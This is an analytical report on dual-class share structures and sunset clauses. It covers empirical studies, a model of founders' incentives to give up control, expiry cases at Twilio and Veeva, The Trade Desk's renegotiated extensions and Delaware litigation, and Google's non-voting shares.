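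As hostile takeovers became more common in the 1980s, companies on the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq could protect themselves with unequal votes, but the New York Stock Exchange barred them. Kim and colleagues paired 22 companies that adopted unequal votes between 1980 and September 1986 with similar companies listed in New York. Between five and eleven quarters later, q at the 22 companies had risen by about 0.28 relative to the New York companies. The ban explains why the New York companies kept equal votes, but the other 22 chose to change, and the sample is small.

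In the researchers' model, when companies differ in only one respect, selection can produce the early premium and later decline only if founders with unequal votes become entrenched more slowly than other founders. Founders with unequal votes would then take fewer private benefits and put in less effort, but the patent and investment results suggest the opposite. Because real companies differ in many respects, this argument weakens the case for selection without ruling it out.

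Selection is least able to explain the rise in the voting premium, because Kim and colleagues found it by following the same dual-class companies over time. The premium also bears most directly on whether a founder will want to stay. Selection therefore casts less doubt on the evidence that control becomes more valuable to the founder than on the evidence that it becomes worse for everyone else.

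Reeb (2026), defending dual-class companies in *The Wrong Comparison*, argues more broadly that calls to restrict unequal votes depend on the choice of comparison group. The results of Cremers and colleagues partly support him, since founder control no longer looked harmful from the first year once they compared similar companies. Reeb adds that markets have not eliminated unequal votes, but their survival doesn't show that other shareholders want them, because usually only the controller can end them.

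In *Family Governance is Not the Problem* (2026), Reeb also points out that sophisticated institutional investors hold more dual-class shares, which is evidence against the idea that only naive investors buy them. But an investor may accept such shares if the price is low enough to make up for the founder's control. Reeb's positive argument is about families whose wealth and name have been tied to a company for decades, which makes their promises to suppliers and employees believable. It applies less well to a founder who has sold most of her shares but kept the votes.

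Adams and Ferreira still consider the evidence on the value of dual-class shares inconclusive. They suggest that researchers have focused too much on entrenchment and too little on founders' visions.

### When a founder keeps her promise

Kim and Michaely call founders' promises to give up control "time inconsistent" because of the commitment problem. They therefore checked whether sunset clauses had worked at 373 dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015.

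About two-thirds of the companies had a sunset clause, but most of these clauses took effect only if insiders transferred their high-vote shares or let their combined stake fall below a threshold. Of the 224 companies with such clauses, 37 had moved to equal votes, only eight of them because of the clause. Kim and Michaely conclude that most sunset clauses are ineffective because insiders can avoid triggering them.

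Time limits worked much better. Of the 17 companies whose charter date had passed, 12 had moved to equal votes, nine of them because of the time limit. The other five had left the stock market before the limit took effect. The sample is tiny, but it shows that founder control can end on time even if the founder would rather keep it.

A simple condition describes the choice she faces when the promise falls due. She gives up control only if

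K < pL + R.

Here K is the value to the founder of keeping control, minus what her shares would gain from equal votes. The chance that an attempt to enforce the promise succeeds is p, and L is what she loses if it does, including control itself and any legal costs or damages. R is what she loses by resisting, whether or not anyone enforces the promise. It includes the harm to her reputation and whatever she must offer other shareholders for their consent to an extension.

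The table applies the condition to one founder at two dates, using illustrative numbers. At either date, she has a 50% chance of facing successful enforcement. If enforcement succeeds, she loses control and pays $40 million in costs and damages.

| Illustrative amounts, in $ million | Soon after the offering | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefits of control | 60 | 150 |
| Her share of the gain from equal votes | 20 (20% of 100) | 30 (10% of 300) |
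| K, the value of keeping control | 40 | 120 |
| L, her loss if enforcement succeeds | 80 | 160 |
| pL, the expected loss | 40 | 80 |
| R, reputation and consent | 30 | 30 |
| pL + R | 70 | 110 |
| Her choice | Gives up control | Keeps control |

Soon after the offering, keeping control is worth $40 million to the founder and resisting would cost her $70 million, so she can sincerely promise to give it up. Ten years later, keeping control is worth $120 million and resisting would cost $110 million, so she would resist. Equal votes would now add three times as much to the company's value, but she owns half as much of it and her private benefits have more than doubled. She would still give up control if the chance of enforcement were above about 56%, or if reputation and consent cost her more than $40 million.

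K also includes the founder's belief in her project. If she minds breaking her word, that adds to R. If Kim and colleagues are right that equal votes often lower a company's value, her own shares would also lose value, which increases K.

The harm to her reputation may also shrink with time. Kim and Michaely note that young companies need more money from outside investors and so have a stronger reason to treat them well. A founder whose company can pay for its own growth has less to fear from disappointing them. If she can also amend the charter with her own votes, p may be close to zero. In the example, she would then leave only if reputation and consent cost her more than $120 million.

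## How founder control has ended in practice

Founders' extra votes have ended as promised at every company known to have reached a fixed date for ending them, but few such dates have arrived. In *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions*, Bertsch, Borrus and Mahoney (2018) counted 25 American companies that had gone public with a simple time limit since 2004. Their count supported the Council of Institutional Investors' 2018 request for compulsory time limits. Seventeen of the 25 had listed since 2015, so most of the dates lay in the 2020s. Only four companies had moved to equal votes by October 2018. The average new limit fell from 10.3 years in 2016 to 7.0 years in 2018.

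### The record so far

Winden also lists 25 companies with time limits, but his list goes back further and includes four whose limits had expired. The industrial group Rockwell reached its ten-year limit in 1997, and the restaurant chain Texas Roadhouse reached its five-year limit in 2009. The discount-voucher site Groupon reached its five-year limit in 2016, and the chip designer MaxLinear reached its seven-year limit in 2017. An insider's *SEC Form 4*, which directors and large shareholders use to report changes in their holdings, dates Groupon's conversion to 31 October 2016.

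Two more time limits expired in 2023. Twilio's *Form 8-K* (2023) reports that every ten-vote share in the communications software company became a one-vote share on 28 June, seven years after the charter took effect. Veeva Systems (2023), another software company, reported that its ten-vote shares changed in the same way on 15 October, when its ten-year limit expired.

A large part of a company's voting power can shift in one day. In June, Veeva Systems (2023) reported 14,498,275 ten-vote shares and 145,691,558 one-vote shares, which gave the ten-vote holders 49.9% of the votes with 9.1% of the shares. If those numbers stayed the same until October, when the ten-vote shares became one-vote shares, the conversion cut those holders' portion of the votes to 9.1%.

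EVO Payments, a card payment processor, went public in May 2018 with four classes of shares. At the end of 2020 it had 32.2 million Class B shares and 1.7 million Class C shares. By 30 September 2021 it had none of either, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2021). A company controlled by people and entities tied to the founder, Rafik Sidhom, kept its financial stake of 32,163,538 units in the underlying business, the same as the number of Class B voting shares that had been eliminated. Berger, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2023), in *Extending Dual Class Stock*, name EVO and Yelp as companies whose sunset clauses took effect.

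Yelp's dilution trigger ended the extra votes on 22 September 2016, before the time limit was reached (Yelp, 2016). The founders of Kayak, a travel search site, sold the company in 2013, a year after it listed and well before its time limit.

| Company | Listed or adopted unequal votes | Original limit | Due date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell | 1987 | 10 years | 1997 | Expired on time |
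| Texas Roadhouse | 2004 | 5 years | 2009 | Expired on time |
| Groupon | 2011 | 5 years | 2016 | Expired on time |
| MaxLinear | 2010 | 7 years | 2017 | Expired on time |
| EVO Payments | 2018 | About 3 years | 2021 | Expired by September 2021 |
| Twilio | 2016 | 7 years | 2023 | Expired on time |
| Veeva | 2013 | 10 years | 2023 | Expired on time |
| Yelp | 2012 | 7 years | 2019 | Ended early, in 2016, through dilution |
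| Kayak | 2012 | 7 years | 2019 | Company sold first, in 2013 |
| The Trade Desk | 2016 | No fixed date at listing | None | Extended |

The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, is the only company in the table whose founder won an extension. It shows that a founder can keep control after agreeing to a sunset clause, but it doesn't count as a failed time limit because Winden does not include it among the companies that listed with a fixed date.

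### How far the record supports a rate

Seven of the nine companies with a fixed date reached it, and the founder's extra votes ended at all seven. Seven cases are too few to establish a reliable rate. If each time limit had only a 65% chance of ending the extra votes, all seven would still succeed about one time in twenty (0.65^7 ≈ 0.049). The record therefore makes it unlikely that time limits usually fail, but about a third of them could fail without contradicting it.

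The table is also incomplete. Nine more companies on Winden's list had expiry dates that could have fallen before the end of 2026, including the data storage company Pure Storage and the estate agency franchisor Re/Max. Winden records only three expired limits among companies that listed between 1994 and 2015, while Kim and Michaely counted nine, though their results point the same way.

A bigger difficulty is that founders choose whether to accept a time limit. Suppose 100 founders take companies public, and 90 of them would fight to keep control when the time came. If only the other ten accept a limit, all ten will give up control on time, and the record will look perfect. Yet a law that imposed the same limit on all 100 would meet resistance from 90. The actual mix is unknown, but fewer than one in ten of the dual-class companies that Minerva examined had a time limit, so this kind of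 selection could have a large effect.

Founders who want to keep control may also accept a time limit because they need investors' money. Winden looked at how share prices changed after the offering at 16 companies with time limits. Prices rose significantly at seven, fell steeply at five and stayed near the offering price at four. So disappointing companies, whose founders might have been glad to leave, were not the only ones with time limits. But share prices don't show how much these founders wanted to stay.

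Some founders may have complied because they had already lost the power to refuse. In June 2023, the holders of Veeva's ten-vote shares were about 354,000 votes short, out of almost 291 million, of being able to amend the charter alone. They could have made up the difference with a small number of one-vote shares, so a determined group might still have tried. But a founder with 70% of the votes would have been in a much stronger position, so compliance at a company like Veeva is weak evidence of what such a founder would do.

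Other cases drop out of the record when companies leave the stock market, as five of Kim and Michaely's 17 did. If the founders who most wanted to avoid equal votes were also the most likely to sell or take their companies private, time limits would look more effective among the remaining companies than they really are. Kayak doesn't fit that pattern, since its founders sold six years before the deadline. A sale also differs from a handover because investors are paid for their shares instead of gaining the power to choose the company's leaders.

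### Why an automatic clause is stronger than a promise to act

Under Veeva's charter, each high-vote share would convert "automatically, without any further action" when the date arrived. Twilio's charter set the time at 5 p.m. in New York on the first trading day on or after the seventh anniversary. Neither conversion required the founder's signature or a court order.

If a founder has only promised to convert her shares, she can keep control by doing nothing, and the other shareholders must find a way to force her to convert them. Under an automatic clause, her control ends on a set date unless she first persuades others to change the charter.

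The founder in the earlier example, for whom keeping control was worth $120 million after ten years, illustrates the difference. With a promise that others had to enforce, she would resist unless their chance of success was above about 56%. Suppose instead that she has an automatic clause, and that asking for an extension would cost her $30 million in reputation and concessions whether or not she got it. If s is her chance of success, she asks only if

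120s > 30,

which means that s must be above 25%. If she needs the approval of unaffiliated shareholders and has a 10% chance of getting it, asking would bring her an expected $12 million at a cost of $30 million. She would let her control end, even though she would rather keep it.

Berger and colleagues expect large investors to reject most extensions of founder control when they have a separate vote, even where an extension would make economic sense. Berger has some interest in presenting that vote as too demanding, because his law firm represented The Trade Desk's founder in obtaining an extension. But if he and his colleagues are right, founders who need that approval will often not ask for it.

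An automatic conversion also leaves little to argue about. At Twilio and Veeva, each high-vote share became one ordinary share with the same claim on profits, so nobody had to put a price on the founder's control.

The conversion is also hard to reverse. Twilio retired its converted high-vote shares, and its charter barred the company from reissuing them. A founder who wanted to undo the conversion would have to win a charter amendment without the extra votes she had just lost. At Veeva, a majority of the high-vote class could have voted to move the conversion date forward, but the clause gave them no right to postpone it.

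A controller with a majority can often amend the charter, so Bertsch and colleagues overstated the case when they described time limits as "not subject to change by the controlling holder." A clause that ends founder control automatically protects investors from a founder who refuses to act, but they need a separate protection against one who changes the clause.

### What the founder loses

Twilio's founder, Jeff Lawson, lost his job about six months after his extra votes ended. He had led the company since 2008. During 2023, two investment firms, Anson Funds and Legion Partners, built up stakes. In November, Anson wrote to the board demanding changes that ranged from selling one of the company's main units to selling the whole company, according to The Daily Upside's *Twilio CEO Resigns Amid Activist Push*. Lawson stepped down as chief executive and left the board on 8 January 2024.

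When Jeff Lawson stepped down as Twilio's CEO and left its board, The Daily Upside concluded that the end of his special voting rights had left him especially vulnerable to outside pressure. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of the company's results. Bloomberg Law's *Twilio’s Jeff Lawson Steps Down From CEO Role and Board* (2024) also cited slowing sales growth, which might have forced him out anyway. Twilio's shares rose 7% on the morning of the news, so investors seem to have welcomed it.

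A founder who sees this happen to others will take the end of her extra votes seriously, even if her charter lets her keep her job. Once votes are equal, shareholders can threaten to dismiss her. A few months after the conversion, she may have to negotiate over a letter like Anson's that she could have ignored a month before it.

Shareholders can sometimes force a founder out of management while he still has control. Winden cites Travis Kalanick, who resigned as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017 under pressure from investors. Bertsch and colleagues note that Uber, which was still private, also adopted equal voting rights. Investors in a private company that needs their support have leverage that shareholders of a profitable listed company may lack.

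### Giving up votes without an obligation

Some controllers give up their extra votes even though no clause requires it. The best evidence on their reasons comes from Germany. In *Timing and Wealth Effects of German Dual Class Stock Unifications*, Dittmann and Ulbricht (2004) studied 89 companies with voting and non-voting shares between 1990 and 2001. In that period, 32 of them chose to convert all their shares into one class with equal votes, a step called unification, though no change in German law forced them to.

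On the day of the announcement, these companies' value rose by an average of 4% more than market movements would explain. Non-voting shares gained 10% and voting shares 3%, although the 3% gain was only marginally significant. The full benefit may have been larger, because investors had partly expected some of the announcements.

The size of the gain gives a rough ceiling on what control had been worth to the people who gave it up. The typical largest shareholder in the sample had a claim on 36.8% of the profits, so if her company's value rose by 4%, her stake gained about 1.5% of the company's value (0.368 × 4%). If her private benefits had been worth more than that, she would have done better to refuse. K, as defined earlier, was negative for her, so she needed neither a threat nor a payment to give up control.

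Dittmann and Ulbricht argue that unequal votes become costly for a controller when she wants to sell shares or the company needs to issue new ones, because investors pay less for the shares. Their results support this. Companies that paid no dividend, which the researchers treat as a sign that a company was short of money, were more likely to unify their shares into a single class, and companies often issued new shares after unifying.

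Control had usually weakened before the controller gave it up. The largest shareholder held an average of 62% of the votes four years before unification, 46% just before it, and 41% two years after. On average, these shareholders had lost their outright majority before they agreed to equal votes. Many gave up an advantage that was already shrinking, which is easier than giving up secure control.

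Companies were less likely to unify their shares when the largest shareholder had more votes. Among companies that did unify them, value rose more when that shareholder had a larger voting block. Voluntary unification therefore seems least likely where other shareholders would gain most from it. The size of the largest block explained about 19% of the variation in gains, and the combined size of all reported blocks explained about 32%. Dittmann and Ulbricht suspect that smaller blockholders had joined the largest shareholder in taking private benefits instead of restraining her.

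The companies seldom gave this explanation. They usually said they wanted to make their shares easier to trade, attract international investors or qualify for a stock index. Only three mentioned better corporate governance. The researchers found little sign that the usual reasons explained either the decision or the rise in value. The reasons a controller gives publicly for giving up power may therefore not reflect her actual motives.

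The 4% gain may not apply elsewhere. Two earlier studies, one of 49 British companies and one of 46 Swiss companies, found no significant effect on total value. Dittmann and Ulbricht attribute this to the use of monthly prices in the British study and to a Swiss legal change that had led investors to expect unification. The German estimate also covers only companies whose controllers had agreed to unification, so it can't show what would happen if a law forced the other 57 to unify.

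Some American founders have also given up their extra votes voluntarily. The founders of Nu Skin, which sells skin-care products, converted all their high-vote shares in 2003. In August 2025 Lyft's two founders left the board and converted their twenty-vote shares, although the company had gone public in 2019 without a sunset clause, according to Jenkins.

Lyft's founders gave up their votes as they were leaving, when control was probably worth less to them. A founder who no longer runs a company has lost much of her status and influence there. If she also plans to sell her shares, she may care more about a higher price than about votes she hardly uses. But without a sunset clause, she can wait until then to give up control, even if the other shareholders most need equal votes earlier.

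Family control can end for a similar reason. Winden cites the law professor Ronald Gilson, who argues that the personal rewards of running a company differ from one generation to the next. An heir may care less than the founder did about leading the business and more about the money she could get by selling it. Winden thinks founders can also come to feel this way once their plans are finished.

Winden argues that dual-class structures often end even without a deadline. He notes that only six of 19 companies in a 1988 study were still listed thirty years later. The rest had been sold or had gone bankrupt, though bankruptcy ends founder control only after investors have lost their money. In his own sample, the founders of five companies, including Kayak and the online retailer zulily, sold them between 2013 and 2017.

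### The price of a negotiated ending

When a controller has no obligation to give up power, the other shareholders may have to pay her to do so. Winden gives two examples of families who agreed to equal votes after pressure from investors. At Hubbell, a maker of electrical equipment, holders of high-vote shares received a special dividend of $200 million in 2015. At Forest City, a property company, they received 1.31 ordinary shares for each high-vote share in 2017, a 31% premium.

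The Forest City premium was about six times the 5.1% average voting premium that Kim and colleagues found in market prices. Persuading a controller to leave can therefore cost far more than the market premium.

In both cases the company paid, so all its shareholders bore the cost. The effect of a premium paid in shares depends on how many high-vote shares there are. If they make up 10% of a company's shares and each converts into 1.31 ordinary shares, the total number of shares rises by 3.1%. The company's value must then rise by 3.1% for the other shareholders to break even. A gain equal to the German average would just cover that.

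A payment can produce a deal where a founder would otherwise refuse. In the earlier example, equal votes after ten years would add $300 million to the company's value but leave the founder, who owns 10% of it, $120 million worse off. Now suppose that the company pays her an amount P. As a shareholder she bears a tenth of that cost, so she accepts if

0.9P > 120,

or if P is above about $133 million. The other shareholders gain $270 million from equal votes and bear 0.9P, so they benefit as long as P is below $300 million. Any payment between $133 million and $300 million leaves both sides better off than permanent founder control.

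Winden thinks such payments are fair. He argues that investors pay less for low-vote shares at the offering, so if they later demand equal votes, they are asking for something they haven't paid for. His argument has some force when the charter never promised equal votes, but much less when it contains a sunset clause, because investors could count on eventually getting equal votes when they decided what the shares were worth. A founder who demanded a payment to honour the clause would be charging them twice for the same votes.

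The possibility of a payment also gives a founder a reason to wait. The more her control reduces the company's value, the more the other shareholders gain from ending it and the more they would be willing to pay. If equal votes would add $600 million in the example instead of $300 million, the most the company could pay without leaving the other shareholders worse off would also double. A founder who expects to sell her control may therefore keep it longest when it does the most harm. At Twilio and Veeva, the date arrived without any such bargaining, and holders of high-vote shares received one ordinary share for each share they gave up.

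## The Trade Desk and the renegotiation of a sunset clause

Jeff Green, co-founder of the advertising technology company The Trade Desk, has twice kept his extra votes from expiring. In 2020, when the company's charter was within months of ending them, he negotiated a new limit. In 2025, as that limit approached, he won another ten years. The 2020 negotiation is unusually well documented because a pension fund sued over it and the court published private emails and details of committee meetings. Fioravanti (2022), in *City Pension Fund for Firefighters and Police Officers v. The Trade Desk*, drew most of these facts from the fund's complaint, which a judge must accept as true when deciding whether a case can go forward.

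### A choice between cash and control

The Trade Desk issued 33.4 million ten-vote shares around its 2016 offering, and about 8.9 million of them went to Green. By March 2020 only 5.2 million remained, almost all of them his, and he had about 55% of the votes. Under the charter, all ten-vote shares would convert once the class fell below 10% of all shares, and on 31 March it stood at 11.2%.

Green was selling shares under a prearranged plan, and the company was issuing one-vote shares to employees. Both lowered the percentage. When he learned in late May how close the trigger was, he cancelled his selling plan and asked his co-founder, David Pickles, not to sell any high-vote shares. He also used one-vote shares to complete part of a sale he had already made, although this meant giving up favourable tax treatment on about $39 million. The finance chief told him that if neither founder sold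 more high-vote shares, the class would very likely stay above 10% until at least the end of September. According to Berger and colleagues, however, the shares going to employees would probably have set off the trigger by early 2021 even if he had stopped selling.

A dilution trigger makes a founder choose between selling shares and keeping control, and Green wanted to do both. The head of investor relations told him he might have more leverage than they thought, because outside the company "no one knows you want to sell shares."

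At October 2020 share counts, his later sales would have set off the trigger. The company then had 5,015,339 high-vote shares and 41,947,749 one-vote shares, so he could have converted and sold about 319,000 high-vote shares before the class fell below 10% of all shares. In the four months after shareholders removed the trigger, he converted and sold 544,139, for $435 million.

### What the committee obtained

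On 3 June 2020 the board gave three outside directors the power to negotiate with Green or turn him down. This special committee hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, Centerview. Green made an offer on 3 August, and he and the committee reached a deal by the end of the month.

| Term | Green's first offer | Committee's reply | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit, from the date of the change | 7 years | 5 years | 5 years |
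| If Green loses his job | Board may end the extra votes if it removed him for cause | Extra votes end if he is removed as chief executive or president for any reason | As the committee asked |
| Dilution trigger | None | A new threshold | None |
| Directors chosen by one-vote shares | None | Some, number open | One on a board of up to eight, two on a larger board |
| Who can call a special meeting | Holders of 10% of the votes | Holders of 20% of the shares | As the committee asked |

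The committee cut two years from Green's offer and won ordinary shareholders a seat or two on the board. Some of the other concessions were worth less than they appear. Ordinary shareholders would have needed about 22% of the one-vote shares to call a meeting under either version of the rule, based on the October share count. Green also offered shareholders the right to act by written consent, without a meeting, while he held more than half of the votes. Acting by written consent normally requires a majority, so nobody could have used that right without him.

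Green paid nothing for the extension. Centerview had advised the committee that governance concessions alone might not be enough for the other shareholders. Based on earlier deals, it ranked a financial incentive as the most valuable economic term and a sunset clause as the least. Green could have provided such an incentive by giving up some of his shares, for instance, but neither side proposed a payment.

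Ordinary shareholders gained a definite end date, but the new limit let Green keep control until 22 December 2025, while the company had expected the old trigger to end it by the second quarter of 2021. A fixed date would have helped shareholders more if the old trigger had been far off.

When shareholders met on 7 December 2020, too few supported the change. The company adjourned the meeting and lobbied for more votes, and on 22 December holders of 52% of the unaffiliated shares approved it. The Trade Desk (2020) reported "overwhelming support" from the ordinary shareholders who voted. Both can be true if the 52% is a fraction of all unaffiliated shares, with unvoted shares counting as votes against.

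The change also needed two-thirds of all votes, but that was much easier to reach. The high-vote shares carried so many votes that support from about 27% of the one-vote shares would have been enough. Green accepted the harder condition, approval by a majority of the unaffiliated shares, because it would protect the deal in court.

The adjournment did not require separate approval from unaffiliated shareholders. It passed by 69.9 million votes to 7.4 million, and the high-vote shares carried 50.2 million votes, enough to pass it alone. Green therefore had the votes to allow more time for unaffiliated shareholders to approve the proposal after they had failed to do so.

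### Entire fairness and the MFW procedure

Under the business judgement rule, Delaware judges usually leave business decisions to directors who are independent, act in good faith and have a rational basis for what they do. The rule does not normally protect a deal that gives a controller something the other shareholders don't get. Courts start by applying a much stricter test to such a deal, entire fairness, which requires the defendants to prove that both the process and the terms were fair. The courts worry that directors and shareholders may approve a bad deal because they fear the controller will retaliate if they refuse.

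Both sides agreed that Green's extension began under the strict test, since he was a controller and the deal preserved his control. But a controller can earn the lighter review by following a procedure that the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed in 2014 in *Kahn v. M & F Worldwide*, a case about a controller buying out the other shareholders. Lawyers call it MFW. It tries to reproduce a bargain between strangers, with a committee to negotiate and the unaffiliated shareholders free to refuse. It has six conditions:

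1. The controller makes the deal depend on approval by both a special committee and a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders.
2. The committee is independent.
3. It can choose its own advisers and give a final no.
4. It takes proper care in negotiating.
5. The unaffiliated shareholders know the important facts when they vote.
6. Nobody coerces them.

If all six conditions hold, the business judgement rule applies, and a plaintiff can proceed only by alleging waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no sensible person would think the company got fair value. If the complaint contains facts that make it reasonably conceivable that any one condition failed, the court goes back to reviewing the deal for entire fairness.

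The choice of test largely decided Green's case. Under MFW, the judge asked only how the committee and the shareholders had come to agree, whereas entire fairness would have required asking whether the committee's concessions were worth more than four years of Green's control.

### The 2022 ruling

The pension fund argued that the committee wasn't independent and that shareholders had voted without important information. In July 2022 Fioravanti rejected both arguments and dismissed the case.

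The fund's challenge to the committee focused on its chair, Lise Buyer. She had earned $175,000 and some stock options as a consultant on the 2016 offering, and the company paid her $535,558 as a director in 2019 and $408,492 in 2020. The judge did not decide whether these sums compromised her independence, because the fund had no substantial case against the other two members and no evidence that she had dominated them. It was then unsettled whether MFW requires every member to be independent, but the fund hadn't raised the question.

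The fund also argued that no independent director would have prolonged unequal voting rights that were about to end. The judge replied that a director could honestly believe a company does best under its founder. On the claim that shareholders got a bad deal, the judge wrote "Maybe it was," and added that under MFW a court may not weigh what each side gave and got.

The fund listed six facts that the company had left out of its proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes. One was that Green wanted to sell shares. The judge thought this was obvious, since the statement disclosed that the high-vote shares were just above the threshold and that Green had proposed removing it. The change would let him keep selling without losing control. But the email about leverage suggests that someone inside the company thought keeping his wish secret would help in a negotiation.

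The company also did not tell shareholders about a discussion of Green's pay. On 3 December 2020, four days before the first shareholder meeting, the board's compensation committee, which included two of the three special committee members, discussed giving him options worth 5% of the company's equity. The judge held that the company didn't have to disclose a preliminary discussion, and the board approved no award until October 2021. Sidley's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Derivative Challenge* (2025) values the final award at $819 million and says it was meant partly to encourage Green to remain chief executive. The company did not ask shareholders to approve the award, and a separate suit over it also failed. The special committee had justified the extension partly by the value of Green's leadership. Shareholders might have bargained harder over his control if they had known that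 the board was also considering paying him to stay.

### Easier rules in Delaware and a move to Nevada

Delaware has since relaxed the rules for controllers. In 2025 it amended Section 144 of its company law to add what Sidley calls "new procedural safe harbors", including for deals with controlling shareholders. Unless the controller is buying out the other shareholders, the amended section requires only one of the two MFW approvals, either from an independent committee or from a majority of the votes cast by unaffiliated shareholders. A founder in Green's position could now get an extension through a committee and a general vote in which the founder's own shares count, without the separate vote that almost stopped Green in 2020.

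The change came too late to affect The Trade Desk, which had already moved to Nevada. When the company proposed the move in 2024, a shareholder sued, alleging that Green wanted to escape Delaware's limits on self-dealing, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trade Desk’s Jeff Green Sued Over Delaware-to-Nevada Relocation* (2024). The shareholder also argued that the move would change parts of the charter, including by giving the company's leaders broader protection from liability, and that these changes needed two-thirds of the votes. The company maintained that the move needed only a majority.

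The Court of Chancery sided with the company on 6 November 2024. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules No Supermajority for Nevada Reincorporation* (2024) explains that the ruling rested on the doctrine of independent legal significance. Under this doctrine, a company that can reach the same result by two legal routes has to meet only the requirements of the route it takes. The charter required a two-thirds vote to amend or repeal certain provisions, but it did not mention converting the company into a Nevada corporation. The higher threshold therefore didn't apply, even though the conversion would affect those provisions.

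Green then had about 49% of the votes. He needed only about 2% of everyone else's votes to reach a majority, whereas he would have needed about 35% of them to reach two-thirds. Legal Dive called approval "virtually a foregone conclusion" under the lower standard, and shareholders approved the move.

The move left the end date of Green's extra votes in place, but the ruling showed that requiring a large vote to amend a sunset clause may not stop a controller from reaching the same result through a merger or by reincorporating in another state. To prevent this, the charter has to name those transactions explicitly.

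### The second extension

In September 2025, three months before Green's extra votes were due to end, the company asked shareholders to move the date to 22 December 2035. An independent committee again reviewed the plan. This time unaffiliated shareholders had no separate vote, and Green could vote all his shares. *Double Trouble* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that Green had 48.4% of the votes. The three largest ordinary shareholders, Vanguard, Baillie Gifford and BlackRock, together owned 23.8% of the one-vote shares but had 12.1% of the votes.

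Quartr's *The Trade Desk (TTD) Proxy Filing summary* (2025) lists a majority vote as the requirement for approving the proposal, which passed. Even if that meant a majority of all outstanding votes, Green would have needed only about 3% of the votes he didn't already hold.

| Decision | Green's votes | Support he needed from other shareholders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, new time limit | About 55% | More than half of unaffiliated shares | Approved by 52% after an adjournment |
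| 2024, move to Nevada | About 49% | About 2% of their votes | Approved |
| 2025, ten more years | 48.4% | About 3% of their votes | Approved |

Green obtained shareholders' consent each time, so he broke no promise in the legal sense. But while unaffiliated shareholders could have stopped him in 2020, and for two weeks did, they could have stopped him in 2025 only if holders of about 97% of the other votes had refused their support. When the person bound by a limit supplies nearly all the votes needed to lift it, the result is weak evidence of what the people protected by the limit want.

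The 2025 vote was also less free because the company put the extension in the same resolution as a waiver of jury trials in internal disputes, so shareholders who wanted one had to accept both. The waiver was minor, and probably few people voted for ten more years of founder control just to get it. But combining the two made the result harder to interpret, because a vote in favour no longer showed support for the extension itself.

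Shareholders also got less in return for the longer extension. In return for less than five years beyond the expected end of his control, Green had accepted a fixed limit, the loss of his extra votes if the company removed him, and directors chosen by ordinary shareholders. For ten more years, according to Quartr, the board committed to a yearly advisory vote on executive pay and clarified that its lead independent director could call meetings of the independent directors.

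The arguments for more time also changed. In August 2020 Green cited market turmoil and the pandemic. In 2025 the company said that advertising was "at a critical juncture." Both may have been true, but a company can nearly always point to a challenge that calls for steady leadership. The 2020 committee did name a period, saying that shareholders would benefit if Green kept control for at least seven to ten years after the offering. The first extension ended nine years after the offering, and the second will end after nineteen.

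Supporters of the second extension can reply that people who bought one-vote shares in 2025 knew how many votes Green had and could have invested elsewhere. Revenue had grown by 26% in 2024, so these shareholders also had reasons to want him to stay. But if most of them wanted that, he had little to lose by asking for their separate approval, as he did in 2020. Thomas Bolger, an analyst at Minerva Analytics, told Grogan-Fenn that a time limit is a sunset clause "in name only" if holders of high-vote shares can vote on extending it. He suggested requiring approval from both all shareholders and independent shareholders voting separately.

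Green was still chief executive when The Trade Desk reported its results for the third quarter of 2026.

### Extension terms written in advance

Berger and colleagues think a founder and investors should settle the terms of any extension before the company goes public, and they use Green's 2020 extension as an example. David Berger's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, represented Green in the negotiation and the lawsuit, and the 2022 ruling lists Berger among Green's lawyers. The paper discloses the firm's role.

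They argue that neither legal standard suits an extension. MFW assumes that unaffiliated shareholders judge each deal by its economic merits, but large funds such as Vanguard and Fidelity follow general policies against unequal votes. When a controller buys out other shareholders, a judge applying entire fairness can compare the price with estimates of the company's value. But there is no accepted way to value five more years under a particular founder, or the concessions she makes in return.

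Investors at the original offering can't tell which founders will seek extensions or get them, so they may pay less for shares in all dual-class companies. A founder who thinks she needs seven years may ask for fifteen because she doubts she could get more time later.

Under the proposal, the charter would state when an extension is allowed, how long it lasts and who must approve it. The conditions could include a target for earnings or market value, better results than competitors, or a milestone such as developing a product. An extension could be automatic if the company met the target, or it could need approval from directors, shareholders or both. Courts would not review an extension for entire fairness if it followed the charter. Goshen and Hamdani propose applying the business judgement rule to all extensions, but the researchers prefer their own approach because they think the rule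 would leave founders too much discretion.

Investors would at least know what they were buying. A founder who promised seven years, with seven more if earnings tripled, would be more honest than one who promised seven and planned to renegotiate. She would also be agreeing to the conditions while she still needed investors' money, before control had become more valuable to her.

The objection is that such a clause weakens the limit from the start. Suppose a charter ends founder control after seven years but adds seven more if the company's value has risen by 50%. If the whole market grew 7% a year, an average company's value would rise by 61% in seven years (1.07^7 ≈ 1.61), and its founder would keep control for fourteen years. Comparing the company with its competitors would set a harder standard, but the founder and her board would write the first draft of the clause and could choose the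 competitors.

Any single target can also produce an arbitrary result. The Trade Desk's revenue growth slowed from 26% in 2024 to 18% in 2025, so a 20% growth target would have extended Green's control in one year and ended it in the next. And meeting a target doesn't show that the company needed founder control to do well.

The proposal also accepts that a founder who missed the charter's targets could still ask for an extension outside them, subject to MFW or entire fairness. She would then have two chances to keep control instead of one. If she had meanwhile moved the company to another state, as Green did, those Delaware standards might not apply to that request.

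## Keeping control through new shares, voting vehicles and changed rules

Jeff Green had to ask shareholders to change a sunset clause, but other founders have kept control longer than expected without changing one. Their companies issued shares with no votes or created a class of shares that makes up for the votes the founders lose by selling shares. Sometimes the bodies that had demanded a limit stopped demanding it.

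### Google's non-voting shares

Google's charter had no sunset clause, but the *2011 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2012, said that dilution from staff pay and acquisitions would "likely undermine this dual-class structure", which kept the founders in control. The founders proposed giving every shareholder one non-voting share, called Class C, for each share they already owned. Google could then use Class C shares for pay and acquisitions.

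Suppose a founder owns 200 of a company's 1,000 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 800, with one vote each. The company then gives out one non-voting share for every existing share.

| What happens next | Founder's stake | Founder's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 71.4% |
| She sells all her non-voting shares | 10% | 71.4% |
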